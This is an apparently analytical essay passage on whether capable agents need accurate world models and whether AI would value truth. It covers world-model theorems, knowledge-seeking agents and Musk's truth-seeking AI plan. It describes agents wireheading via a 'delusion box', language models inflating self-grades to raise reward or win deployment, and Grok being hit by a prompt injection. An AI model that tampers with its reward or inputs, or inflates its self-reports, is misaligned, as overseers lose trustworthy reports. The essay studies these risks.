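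According to the theorem, if the payoffs and prior probabilities are chosen at random and there are n possible signals, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which is one-half for five signals and 0.98 for 101. The proof derives this figure by counting the ways the two perceivers could favour the same signal, as if their favourites were unrelated. But both favourites depend on the same payoffs and probabilities. If each signal leaves little doubt about the state of the world, the two perceivers will usually favour the same signal, so the figure is a poor guide to how a well-informed perceiver would fare.

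A more basic problem is that the Truth perceiver, which loses this contest, does not have accurate beliefs. After signal 2, it acts as if food C were certain, when its probability is only 0.6. That certainty has an expected score of 0.8 across the three foods under Brier's original rule, in which lower scores are better. The full set of probabilities, which the Fitness-only perceiver uses, has an expected score of 0.56. The Fitness-only perceiver is the same as the agent in Good's theorem, and its victory shows that acting on all one's probabilities beats acting on a best guess.

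A defender can reply that the winning animal doesn't need the probabilities, because natural selection could do the averaging over many generations and leave the animal with only a preference for signal 2. The abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* presents the result as conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world, which Prakash and colleagues reject.

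This reply works as long as the payoffs stay the same. Suppose food B becomes worth 10 and the others become worthless. Signal 1 is now worth 6.9 on average and signal 2 is worth 2. An animal that knows the probabilities can switch at once, but one that has only a preference for signal 2 will keep choosing it. Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem survives changing payoffs because both perceivers face the same payoffs at any given moment. That is true of a perceiver that recalculates its averages each time the payoffs change, but it needs the probabilities to do so.

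### One perceptual system, many goals

Berke and colleagues develop this objection with their own simulations, in which the frogs also eat fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. A frog whose perception is tuned to egg-laying sees both the freshest and the saltiest pools as red, so it often looks for food in the wrong place. It could avoid this if the colours it saw changed with its goal, but human perception doesn't seem to work like that. People who learn that the two lines in a visual illusion are equally long still see them as unequal. Psychologists dispute how far goals can influence perception, and the argument applies only if perception stays fixed when goals change.

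The simulations keep the eleven quantities and two colours of the earlier models. Each run begins with 1,000 agents that assign colours to quantities at random. In every generation, each agent makes 100 choices. It knows the current payoffs, works out which colour has the higher average payoff, and picks something of that colour. Agents that earn more leave more offspring, which inherit their colour schemes with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues count a colour scheme as accurate, or *veridical*, if a single boundary separates smaller quantities from larger ones. Only about 1% of the possible schemes are veridical.

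With one set of payoffs, an accurate scheme came to dominate in 8% of runs, mostly because the payoffs happened to be higher at one end of the scale. This share rose to 12% with five sets, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The variety of goals also mattered. When agents had just two goals, an accurate scheme dominated in every run if the payoffs were very different, but in only about a tenth of runs if the goals were nearly identical.

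This is good evidence that varied goals favour accuracy, though only of a coarse kind, since the winning agents could only tell more from less. Berke and colleagues also expect perception to specialise again if it has more dimensions than the agent has goals, because each dimension could then serve its own goal. They suggest the interface theory may be right about dung beetles.

The frog's colours are fixed, but engineers could build an artificial agent with a network that processes camera images differently for each goal, letting it use a separate fiction for each. The agent would have no fiction for a new goal, so this approach suits a narrow system better than a general one.

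### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

AI researchers have had a similar dispute. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. On the other side, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 to have proved that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But even a rule that always takes the same action counts as a model in their theorem, so it can't settle whether a successful agent knows anything.

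Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must track what causes what if it is to keep performing well however the causes around it change. A thermostat is not such an agent, as Levine points out. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool the room when it should warm it.

In the theorem's setting, an agent makes a decision and receives a score that depends on that decision and the state of the world. An experimenter intervenes on the world, for example by fixing a variable or hiding one of the agent's observations, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must come within δ of the best possible average score under every intervention. The theorem also assumes that the experimenter knows how the score works and that the agent's decision affects only the score, so it doesn't cover long chains of consequences.

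The proof extracts the agent's model by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Levine illustrates this with a choice between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of bacterial infections and no viral ones, while treatment B cures 60% of viral infections and no bacterial ones. The experimenter gradually raises the share of bacterial cases, α. The best agent switches from B to A when 0.9α = 0.6(1 − α), or α = 0.4. From that switching point, the experimenter can infer that B is two-thirds as effective as A, without knowing either cure rate beforehand.

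Repeating this with other interventions yields enough equations to find the remaining probabilities. If δ is zero, the agent's choices are enough to work out exactly which variables influence the score and how, except in rare cases such as perfect ties. If δ is small, the error in the extracted model grows in proportion to δ.

### Longer goals require more accurate models

The follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), studies agents whose actions do have long chains of consequences. The environment stays the same, but the agent must achieve many different goals in it. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. The agent may or may not know each *transition probability* P, the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

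A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. So δ is 0 for a perfect agent, and 0.5 for one that may succeed only half as often as it could. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent is rational or that it plans.

To see how the extraction works, suppose a delivery drone has a 0.7 probability of success each time it tries to land on a windy roof. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the drone the goal of turning on a red or blue light and then making 50 attempts. If the light is red, the drone achieves the goal when at most r attempts succeed, and if it is blue, when more than r succeed. The observer asks which light the drone would choose for each value of r from 0 upwards.

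A perfect agent chooses blue up to r = 34 and red from r = 35, where "at most r" becomes the more likely outcome. The observer, who has watched no landings, divides 35 by 50 and gets 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose the less likely outcome only if that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. It must still choose blue up to r = 33 and red from r = 36, so the observer's estimate will lie between 0.68 and 0.72.

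Each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the light as one, so this goal has n = 101. In general, the error in the extracted probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7, the bound takes these values:

| Length of goals (n) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that achieves very long goals only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still have a fairly accurate model. For nearly perfect agents, the model's error shrinks faster than the table suggests, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

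The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent with n = 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. So an agent can be very competent by this standard and still badly misjudge an unlikely disaster.

Agents that care only about the next step don't need a model either. A drone choosing between two landing sites only has to identify the better one, and it will make the same choice whether the chances of landing safely are 70% and 60% or 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent with one-step goals can't be used to infer a useful bound on any transition probability.

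They also tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

One might object that the proof assumes most of what it sets out to show. Choosing a light amounts to betting on how often landings succeed, so it isn't surprising that an agent that wins such bets knows the odds. The objection has some force, since delivery drones aren't asked to do this in practice. Richens and colleagues reply that their goals are only one convenient set and that others would probably work as well. That seems plausible for tasks that require comparing risky plans, such as deciding whether to repair a machine or fetch an engineer, but they haven't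 proved it for everyday tasks in general.

### Extensions in 2026

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an observer can still extract a model from an agent that sometimes chooses at random, provided δ is below one-half, though the error bound is larger. The paper also extends the result to agents that can't see the full state of the environment, and shows that the agent only needs to be competent at a much smaller set of goals.

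*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average, which is closer to how people evaluate real systems. Average performance is most informative about the agent's beliefs on questions where mistakes lower performance the most. An agent that always takes the wrong side of a 90–10 bet wins 89% less often than it could. An agent that always takes the wrong side of a 55–45 bet wins only 18% less often, so it can do quite well overall without knowing which side of a close bet is more likely to win.

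Good performance also requires memory when the agent can't see everything. Suppose a wind gauge reads zero on two occasions, but the agent saw it jam the day before one of them. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two occasions, the agent must make the same bet both times. If the right bets are opposite and each is 90% likely to win, the agent will have only a 10% chance of winning on one of the occasions.

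Nayebi also finds limits on what an agent's choices reveal about its beliefs. An agent that accepts an even bet on wind will do so whether it thinks the chance is 60% or 90%, so even perfect betting at fixed odds need not reveal its probabilities. To find them, an observer must vary the odds and see where the agent switches. Even this does not reveal *counterfactuals*, meaning what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. A drone may correctly estimate that landings succeed 70% of the time on one roof and 60% on another, yet be unable to predict whether the second would have worked on the days when the first failed.

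### What the results cover

All these results concern accuracy about whatever affects the agent's success. As Nayebi stresses, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test. A drone that handles every delivery well must be roughly right about wind and roofs, but it could be wrong about the age of the universe or have no opinion on it. A general-purpose assistant has less room for such errors, because its tasks test more of its beliefs.

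The theorems also leave open what form the model takes. Richens and colleagues claim only that an agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy their theorem. An encoded model may be enough for someone who defines beliefs as the probabilities that guide an agent's choices, but someone who thinks an agent must store and consult its beliefs would also have to look inside the system.

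The proofs don't require the agent to want the truth. The drone's goals concern landings, and it could achieve them all with fixed habits from its training, without ever seeking new information.

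## Whether an AI would value truth for its own sake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a superintelligent AI would investigate the world, but they see no reason why it would value doing so for its own sake. They make this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book warning against building such an AI. They think it is a mistake to expect a superintelligence to be curious, as people often do because the humans who discover the most tend to enjoy discovering things.

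### Investigating without curiosity

Their argument starts from the undisputed premise that an agent has to investigate unfamiliar things to predict and steer the world. In humans, the emotion of curiosity drives much of this investigation. We wonder about a strange noise, enjoy finding its cause, and approve of ourselves for wondering. A capable AI might not need this emotion to learn, since it could investigate in order to predict and steer the world.

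That conclusion leaves out another option, in which an AI estimates the value of information and investigates whenever that value exceeds the time and resources needed. One objection is that nobody can estimate the value of some discoveries in advance, as when someone digs up an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could notice that such surprises happen and adopt a policy for them. It might always look into squawking noises in the bathroom, dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort, and adjust the policy as results come in. Human curiosity works like a policy of this kind, but evolution tuned it long before science existed. Many students still find Thor's anger a more enjoyable explanation of lightning than the mathematics, which is far more useful.

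The remaining premise is that an AI without a love of discovery has no reason to add one. Suppose an AI wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It may correctly predict that if it made itself curious, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it also predicts that it would then spend resources on discovery instead of cubes, so it doesn't make the change. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the change to taking a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. Opening car doors helps people buy groceries, but the drug wouldn't, and someone addicted to it might keep opening the door instead of driving to the store.

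This argument is convincing for an agent whose goals are already settled, but the same reasoning gives an agent that loves truth a reason to keep doing so. An AI that wants knowledge for its own sake can foresee that removing the desire would leave it with less knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation, unless it preferred to keep the drive. So the argument shows that intelligence alone wouldn't create a love of truth. Whether a particular AI has one depends mostly on its training.

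They concede that training may mix some instrumental strategies into language models' final values, as happened with humans, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth learning. They consider pure calculation the most likely outcome, but not certain. They are more confident that AIs won't care about curiosity in its specifically human form.

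The concession matters because estimating the value of information takes computation. Levine's point that designers can replace long planning with a built-in bonus for learning also applies to training. An AI with limited computation might do better by following a crude preference for novelty than by calculating what each discovery is worth. Calculation may be the most efficient method for a superintelligence, but that is less clear for the weaker systems that come before it.

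An AI that values knowledge only as a means to other goals could behave like a curious one for a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and the resources of a galaxy trying every plausible kind. Once it no longer expected to find a worthwhile improvement, it would switch to making the best one forever. An AI that loved discovery would have a reason to keep experimenting.

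### The orthogonality thesis

This argument relies on Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant AI could want truth or only cubes. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely each one is. Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form, which holds that pursuing a strange goal intelligently involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

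Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* gives perhaps the best case against the strong form. An agent represents its goal using concepts, and learning changes those concepts. Paperclips are a natural category for a mind at about the human level. A mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics would have to translate "paperclip" into those terms, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for this. An AI's goals may therefore change as its beliefs improve.

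Taylor also shows that different beliefs and values can produce identical choices. The earlier wind farm operator, who thinks wind is 70% likely, values contract A, which pays 100 if the wind blows, at 70, and contract B, which pays 60 regardless, at 60. A second operator might think wind is only 50% likely but value each unit of income 1.4 times as much on windy days and 0.6 times as much on calm ones. This operator also values A at 70 (0.5 × 140) and B at 60 (0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 36), and the two agree on the expected value of every other possible contract. Nobody could tell from their choices alone which of them has the more accurate belief about wind, which is why Richens and Everitt's method for extracting an agent's model requires the experimenter to know how the agent's score works.

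If Taylor is right, some AIs may have no clear boundary between wanting truth for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. Taylor observes that people sometimes reclassify a value as final or instrumental while behaving much as before. But this observation gives no reason to expect goals to drift towards truth in particular. Taylor also rejects the idea, suggested in the philosopher Nick Land's writing, that final goals converge as intelligence grows.

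The best argument that AIs would converge on valuing truth for its own sake is about competition. Agents that want knowledge and intelligence directly might outcompete agents that have to keep relating everything they learn to some other goal, such as making cubes. This could matter if many AIs compete for a long time. But competition rewards getting knowledge, whatever the motive, and a cube-maker with serious rivals has every reason to get it too. Remembering what the knowledge is for would have to take a lot of extra effort to determine which agents win, and nobody has measured how much it takes.

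*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a biological version of the objection. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because knowledge and values evolved together in living things, both serving survival and growth. The comparison has some merit, since training also shapes an AI's abilities and motives together. But on this account, what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This suggests a selective curiosity, and animals do show little interest in subjects they don't need to understand, such as fundamental physics.

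### Agents that want only knowledge

Even if intelligence doesn't make an AI value truth for its own sake, a designer could try to build that in. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) defines an agent that needs no teacher or reward and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and plans for the greatest reward. No real computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers can prove things about it.

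A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment. It gives each hypothesis ν a probability w(ν), and each hypothesis gives a probability ν(e) to the next observation e. The agent's overall probability for e is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e).

There are two main ways to turn this into a desire for knowledge. An *entropy-seeking* agent wants to be surprised, so its utility from observing e is

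−log₂ ξ(e).

An observation with probability 1/2 is worth one bit, and one with probability 1/256 is worth eight. An *information-seeking* agent, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced, wants to become less uncertain about which hypothesis is true. Its utility is

Ent(w) − Ent(w | e),

where Ent(w) = −Σ_ν w(ν) log₂ w(ν) measures its uncertainty before the observation and Ent(w | e) measures it afterwards.

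On average, the surprise in an observation equals the information it provides about the hypotheses plus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. In a world without randomness, the two agents therefore expect the same utility from any single observation. Their expected utilities differ for a screen of static. Suppose the screen shows one of 256 patterns at random each second, as every hypothesis predicts. Each agent could instead open a box containing either a red or a blue ball, or read a wind gauge that is right 90% of the time, where wind and calm are equally likely.

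| Observation | Expected surprise (bits) | Randomness (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy screen | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Closed box | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wind gauge | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Box, once opened | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy-seeking agent always prefers the screen to everything else, because each new pattern is a surprise. The information-seeking agent ignores the screen, opens the box once and then reads the gauge.

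Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built approximate versions of both kinds of agent and placed them in a ten-by-ten maze with a source of noise next to the starting point. The entropy-seeking agents stayed and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze normally. But the information-seeking agent needs more computation, because when it plans ahead it has to recalculate its uncertainty at every step it simulates. In the worst case, this multiplies the computation by the number of hypotheses, so with one hypothesis per square of the maze, it could take a hundred times as much.

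The information-seeking agent is the closest thing in this literature to an AI that wants truth. Orseau and colleagues prove that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it never takes, and that it avoids traps it couldn't escape. It still may not settle every question. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards, which no observation before Tuesday can rule out. No one has shown that an ordinary computer can seek information perfectly, either. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a program can approach a nearly optimal version by improving its answer indefinitely, but it may never be able to tell when the answer is good enough.

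This agent's utility function also determines which truths it seeks, but it ranks them strangely because it counts only bits of information. If the number of dust motes on a desk is equally likely to be any of 64 values, counting them is worth six bits, while learning whether a drug cures a disease is worth at most one. The agent might still study the drug first if the result would help it answer many other questions, but curing people would add nothing to its utility.

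### The delusion box

An agent can also get what it wants by tampering with its own senses. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the world and the agent's inputs that runs any program the agent gives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can make it show a sunny sky during a storm or report a perfect reward for doing nothing. This resembles *wireheading*, a name that comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to press a lever that stimulated their brains' pleasure centres.

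They considered four agents, each of which has learned that such a box probably exists.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward in its input | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Inputs that show its goal achieved | Feeds itself those inputs |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next input correctly | Makes its inputs predictable |
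| Knowledge-seeking | Inputs that rule out many hypotheses | Avoids using it regularly |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it behaves honestly in a world that has a box. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P, because it gets 1 if the box exists and no less than 0 otherwise. If it behaves honestly, it expects at most Pr + (1 − P), even assuming a perfect reward wherever there is no box. It will therefore use the box once P > Pr + 1 − P, which simplifies to

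P > 1/(2 − r).

With an average honest reward of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. With 0.9 it is about 0.91, so an agent that does well honestly has to be more confident that the box exists. These figures are upper limits, because the calculation assumes the best case for honesty and the worst case for tampering. If the agent lost nothing by trying a box that turned out not to exist, any chance of its existence would be enough.

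The goal-seeking agent values success half as much for each step of delay. If it could use the box to fake success in one step but would need four steps to achieve it, the box is worth using when P exceeds 2^(1−4), or one-eighth.

The prediction-seeking agent's behavior is the most surprising of the four, because its goal seems to be accuracy. Once it is more than 50% confident that the box exists, it programs the box to produce something simple, such as an endless row of zeros, and predicts it perfectly. An agent that aimed only for a good Brier score on its own future inputs could do the same. Its forecasts would be accurate even though it knew almost nothing about the world. So rewarding an AI for correct predictions isn't enough to make it seek truth if it also controls what it has to predict.

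The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box, since it already knows what its own program will produce. It may experiment with the box to learn how it works, but after that it can learn more from the outside world. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited to a world full of ways to deceive oneself. However, they used an entropy-seeking definition, so their agent could still get stuck observing a source of real randomness.

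Their reasoning is also informal in places. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and give full proofs only where they can. The claim about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly applies only to a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

An agent can use the delusion box to alter its input and still have true beliefs. The reward-seeking agent needs to change only its reward, so it can leave the rest of its input alone and know that the reward is fake. It may even have a strong interest in the truth about some things. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can rewrite the agent's code, in at least one simple case the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive. Such an agent benefits from learning about threats to its code, but it will stop exploring if exploration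 itself looks dangerous. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because they have to replace their view of the world to benefit from the box and may then fail to notice a threat.

### Goals about the world

The agents that misuse the box all have goals about their inputs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes giving an agent goals about the world instead. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then evaluates what the model implies is happening, including things it can't currently see. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. Because he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing whether they are well.

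He illustrates this with a small mathematical example. An environment has three hidden switches that move through a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent can observe two of the switches and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations, which serves as its delusion box.

While the agent watches the real switches, it can work out the third one exactly. If it overwrites its observations, it can no longer see when the pattern breaks, so its guesses get steadily worse. After 100 steps, it would be right only about 66% of the time. The agent foresees this and leaves its observations alone. It wants accurate observations only because it needs them to score points, and false ones can't earn it any.

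The same reasoning applies to the titanium cube AI if it wants cubes rather than the sight of them. Filling its cameras with imaginary cubes would make it worse at producing real ones. Valuing truth for its own sake is therefore not the only protection against self-deception, and goals about the world are probably much more useful to the people who build an AI.

Hibbard demonstrates this with examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general. If the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to keep observing, so it would have no reason to keep its inputs accurate. The designer must also describe the goal in terms that match something in the model the agent eventually learns. The agent also needs a reasonably good model to begin with. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for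 a hair dryer, which is a more immediate danger than wireheading.

A further difficulty arises if the agent has to learn its goal. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter agree with Hibbard that an agent whose utility depends only on the real state of the world has no incentive to delude itself. But an agent that infers its goal from evidence may be able to tamper with that evidence so that it points to a goal that is easier to satisfy, and it could do this while being careful to get every other fact right.

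### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have language models evaluate their own work, which can give a model some control over its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model has complete control over its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

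In one condition, the model's reward was an external score for its answer. In a second, the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the external score. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward. Comparing the two self-grading conditions separates the effect of letting the model control its reward from ordinary overconfidence.

When the grades Llama gave its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Across the experiment, self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by as much as 0.92 when they determined the reward, and by 0.55 when they didn't affect it. The gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where right and wrong answers are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right.

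These accuracy figures may be too low. The experiment scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words they share with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. This may account for some of the apparent overconfidence, but not for the large difference between the two self-grading conditions, because both were scored with ROUGE.

The results fit the reward-seeking agent's behaviour with the delusion box, but they don't show that either model wanted high grades or believed its summaries were good. Training strengthened whatever output earned reward, and giving a high grade was the easiest way to earn it. A model could learn to report 1.0 every time while still representing internally that the summary was poor. The experiment measured the models' reports, so it is better evidence about honesty than about belief.

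Both models are also far weaker than current ones. Africa and Ting found that separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation, but considerable overconfidence about summaries remained. They warn that a model that understands its situation might still inflate its grades, even if they never enter its reward, because they affect whether people trust or deploy it.

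## Training an AI to seek truth

Elon Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023 to understand the universe, and has argued ever since that an AI devoted to truth would be the safest kind. His critics doubt that such an AI would treat people well, and doubt even more that anyone could build it. Developers train an AI by rewarding its answers, and an answer can earn a reward without being true or honest.

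### Why Musk thinks truth-seeking is safe

Musk originally argued that a maximally curious AI would want to keep us because it would find us interesting. In a July 2023 talk, reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023), he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". In his view, all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system are probably less interesting than people.

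Elon Musk preferred the goal of seeking truth to a set of moral rules because someone would have to choose the rules. He also feared that teaching an AI what is good teaches it what is bad, and that the AI might then switch from good to bad. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes both reasons in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an agent can understand the universe only if it exists, is curious and doesn't delude itself. It also needs intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, so it will want more of both, and more varieties of each. It will want to see how humanity develops. Killing everyone would free up material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots and would destroy the information humanity provides.

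Musk told Patel that these are "only probabilities". He believes humans can't stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, so the best they can do is give it good values, and this is the best goal he has thought of. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quotes Rob Bensinger's reply that people could instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

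### Whether a truth-seeker would keep people alive and free

Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander points out, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest in human flourishing, just as scientists who occasionally built colonies of very happy rats went back to less pleasant experiments once they had seen what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy and free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths.

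Patel raised the same worry by pointing out that humans try to understand the universe but don't try to expand chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to give them protected zones. This shows that a curious and powerful species can spare a weaker one, but humans also have motives besides curiosity, such as compassion. A protected zone is also much less than the growing human civilisation Musk hopes for.

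Neither of the formal knowledge-seeking agents has a lasting reason to prefer a world with humans in it. An information-seeking agent values people only while it can still learn from them, and it treats whatever remains unpredictable about them as noise. An entropy-seeking agent keeps valuing unpredictable behaviour, but it values a screen of static more than people because static is less predictable.

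Musk's best reply is that extinction is irreversible, so an agent that doesn't yet know which questions it will want to ask has a reason not to destroy a unique source of evidence. This reason applies to an AI with almost any ambitious goal. But it is only a reason to preserve the evidence, which the AI could do by scanning people's brains, storing the data and running simulations, as Alexander suggests, or by keeping a small population in captivity.

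Mowshowitz adds that Musk compares humanity only with rocks and with identical robots. An AI that maximised how interesting the world is would compare us with everything else it could build from the same atoms, including many different kinds of robots. If it aimed instead to understand where humanity is going, that would be easiest if humanity stopped developing.

Patel also objected that a mind can seek the truth about nature while serving a terrible cause, since physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered real physics. Musk answered that those physicists had to be truth-seeking for their work to succeed, and that people stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may excuse some of the physicists, but it supports Patel's point, because their accurate beliefs about rockets did not determine how the rockets were used.

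### The danger of contradictions

Musk later argued that developers make an AI dangerous when they train it to say things it doesn't believe, or give it axioms that can't all be true. He told Patel that such an AI could "go insane and do terrible things". His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and not to let them know about it, so it concludes that it must deliver them dead.

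Mathematics supports part of this argument. Suppose training forces an AI to be 90% confident that a bridge is safe and also 90% confident that it is unsafe. One claim must be true and the other false, so the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, which total 0.82. If the AI gave each claim 50%, the total would be 0.5. Neither total depends on which claim is true, so contradictory beliefs of this kind are less accurate than an available alternative in every possible case.

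HAL's problem is different because it comes from conflicting orders rather than conflicting beliefs. HAL could be right about every fact and still kill the crew. Mowshowitz reads the story as one about an AI that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. On that reading, HAL needed an order that put the astronauts' lives first, and caring more about truth would not have helped.

Musk has a stronger case against training an AI to say what it doesn't believe, since that directly rewards dishonesty. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is a problem. Leading companies work hard to stop their models from offending users, which makes the models evasive and may bias some of their answers. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that how a model talks early in training has much to do with what it would pursue as a superintelligence.

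### Instilling exactly this goal

Even if truth were a safe goal, developers would have to give it to an AI, and they can reward only what they see the AI do. Alexander imagines training that rewards every curious-seeming action until the AI explores the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. Several different goals would produce this behaviour:

- The AI may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it could destroy the solar system, because it would know everything about an empty one.
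- It may be curious only about things that already exist. It might then ban people from having children, who would complicate what it is trying to learn.
- It may be drawn to complexity by some mathematical definition, and replace people with random noise, which is more complex.

The last possibility resembles the entropy-seeking agent, which prefers static even though its designer specified its goal exactly. People are far more curious about some truths than others, and their preferences depend on everything else they care about. A developer who wanted an AI with the right sort of curiosity would have to specify those preferences, which might be nearly as hard as specifying a morality.

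Alexander admires Musk's motives and shares his dislike of fixing one culture's values in a machine forever. He recommends starting with AIs that follow orders. Musk could order such an AI to be maximally curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, but he could not take back a built-in goal. Alexander also doubts that a moral AI might flip into its opposite. In 2023 he found that ChatGPT showed no sign of turning Nazi, although OpenAI had trained it hard against Nazism. He adds that a curious AI could just as well flip into one that prefers dull things, such as moon rocks.

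Grok, xAI's chatbot, is the closest thing to a test of Musk's approach. He called it "maximally truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2025). Within days of Grok 3's release, users shared screenshots in which Grok said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI's engineering chief called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it. Grok also told some users who pressed it for a straight answer that Musk "spreads lies".

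Later in 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are critics of the plan, report that Musk called Grok "too eager to please and be manipulated". He had tried rewriting its instructions and concluded that the problem was in the underlying model. His remedy was to train new versions on cleaner data.

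The problems continued in August 2026, when a prompt injection led Grok to make false accusations against Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). A prompt injection is text that a model reads and wrongly treats as an instruction.

Grok's record doesn't test whether a truth-seeking superintelligence would spare humanity, because Grok isn't a superintelligence and may not have truth as a goal. A willingness to criticise its owner could even count in its favour. The record is better evidence for the critics' other claim, because xAI wanted a truthful model and told Grok to make only well-substantiated claims, but this wasn't enough to produce one reliably.

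### What right-or-wrong marking rewards

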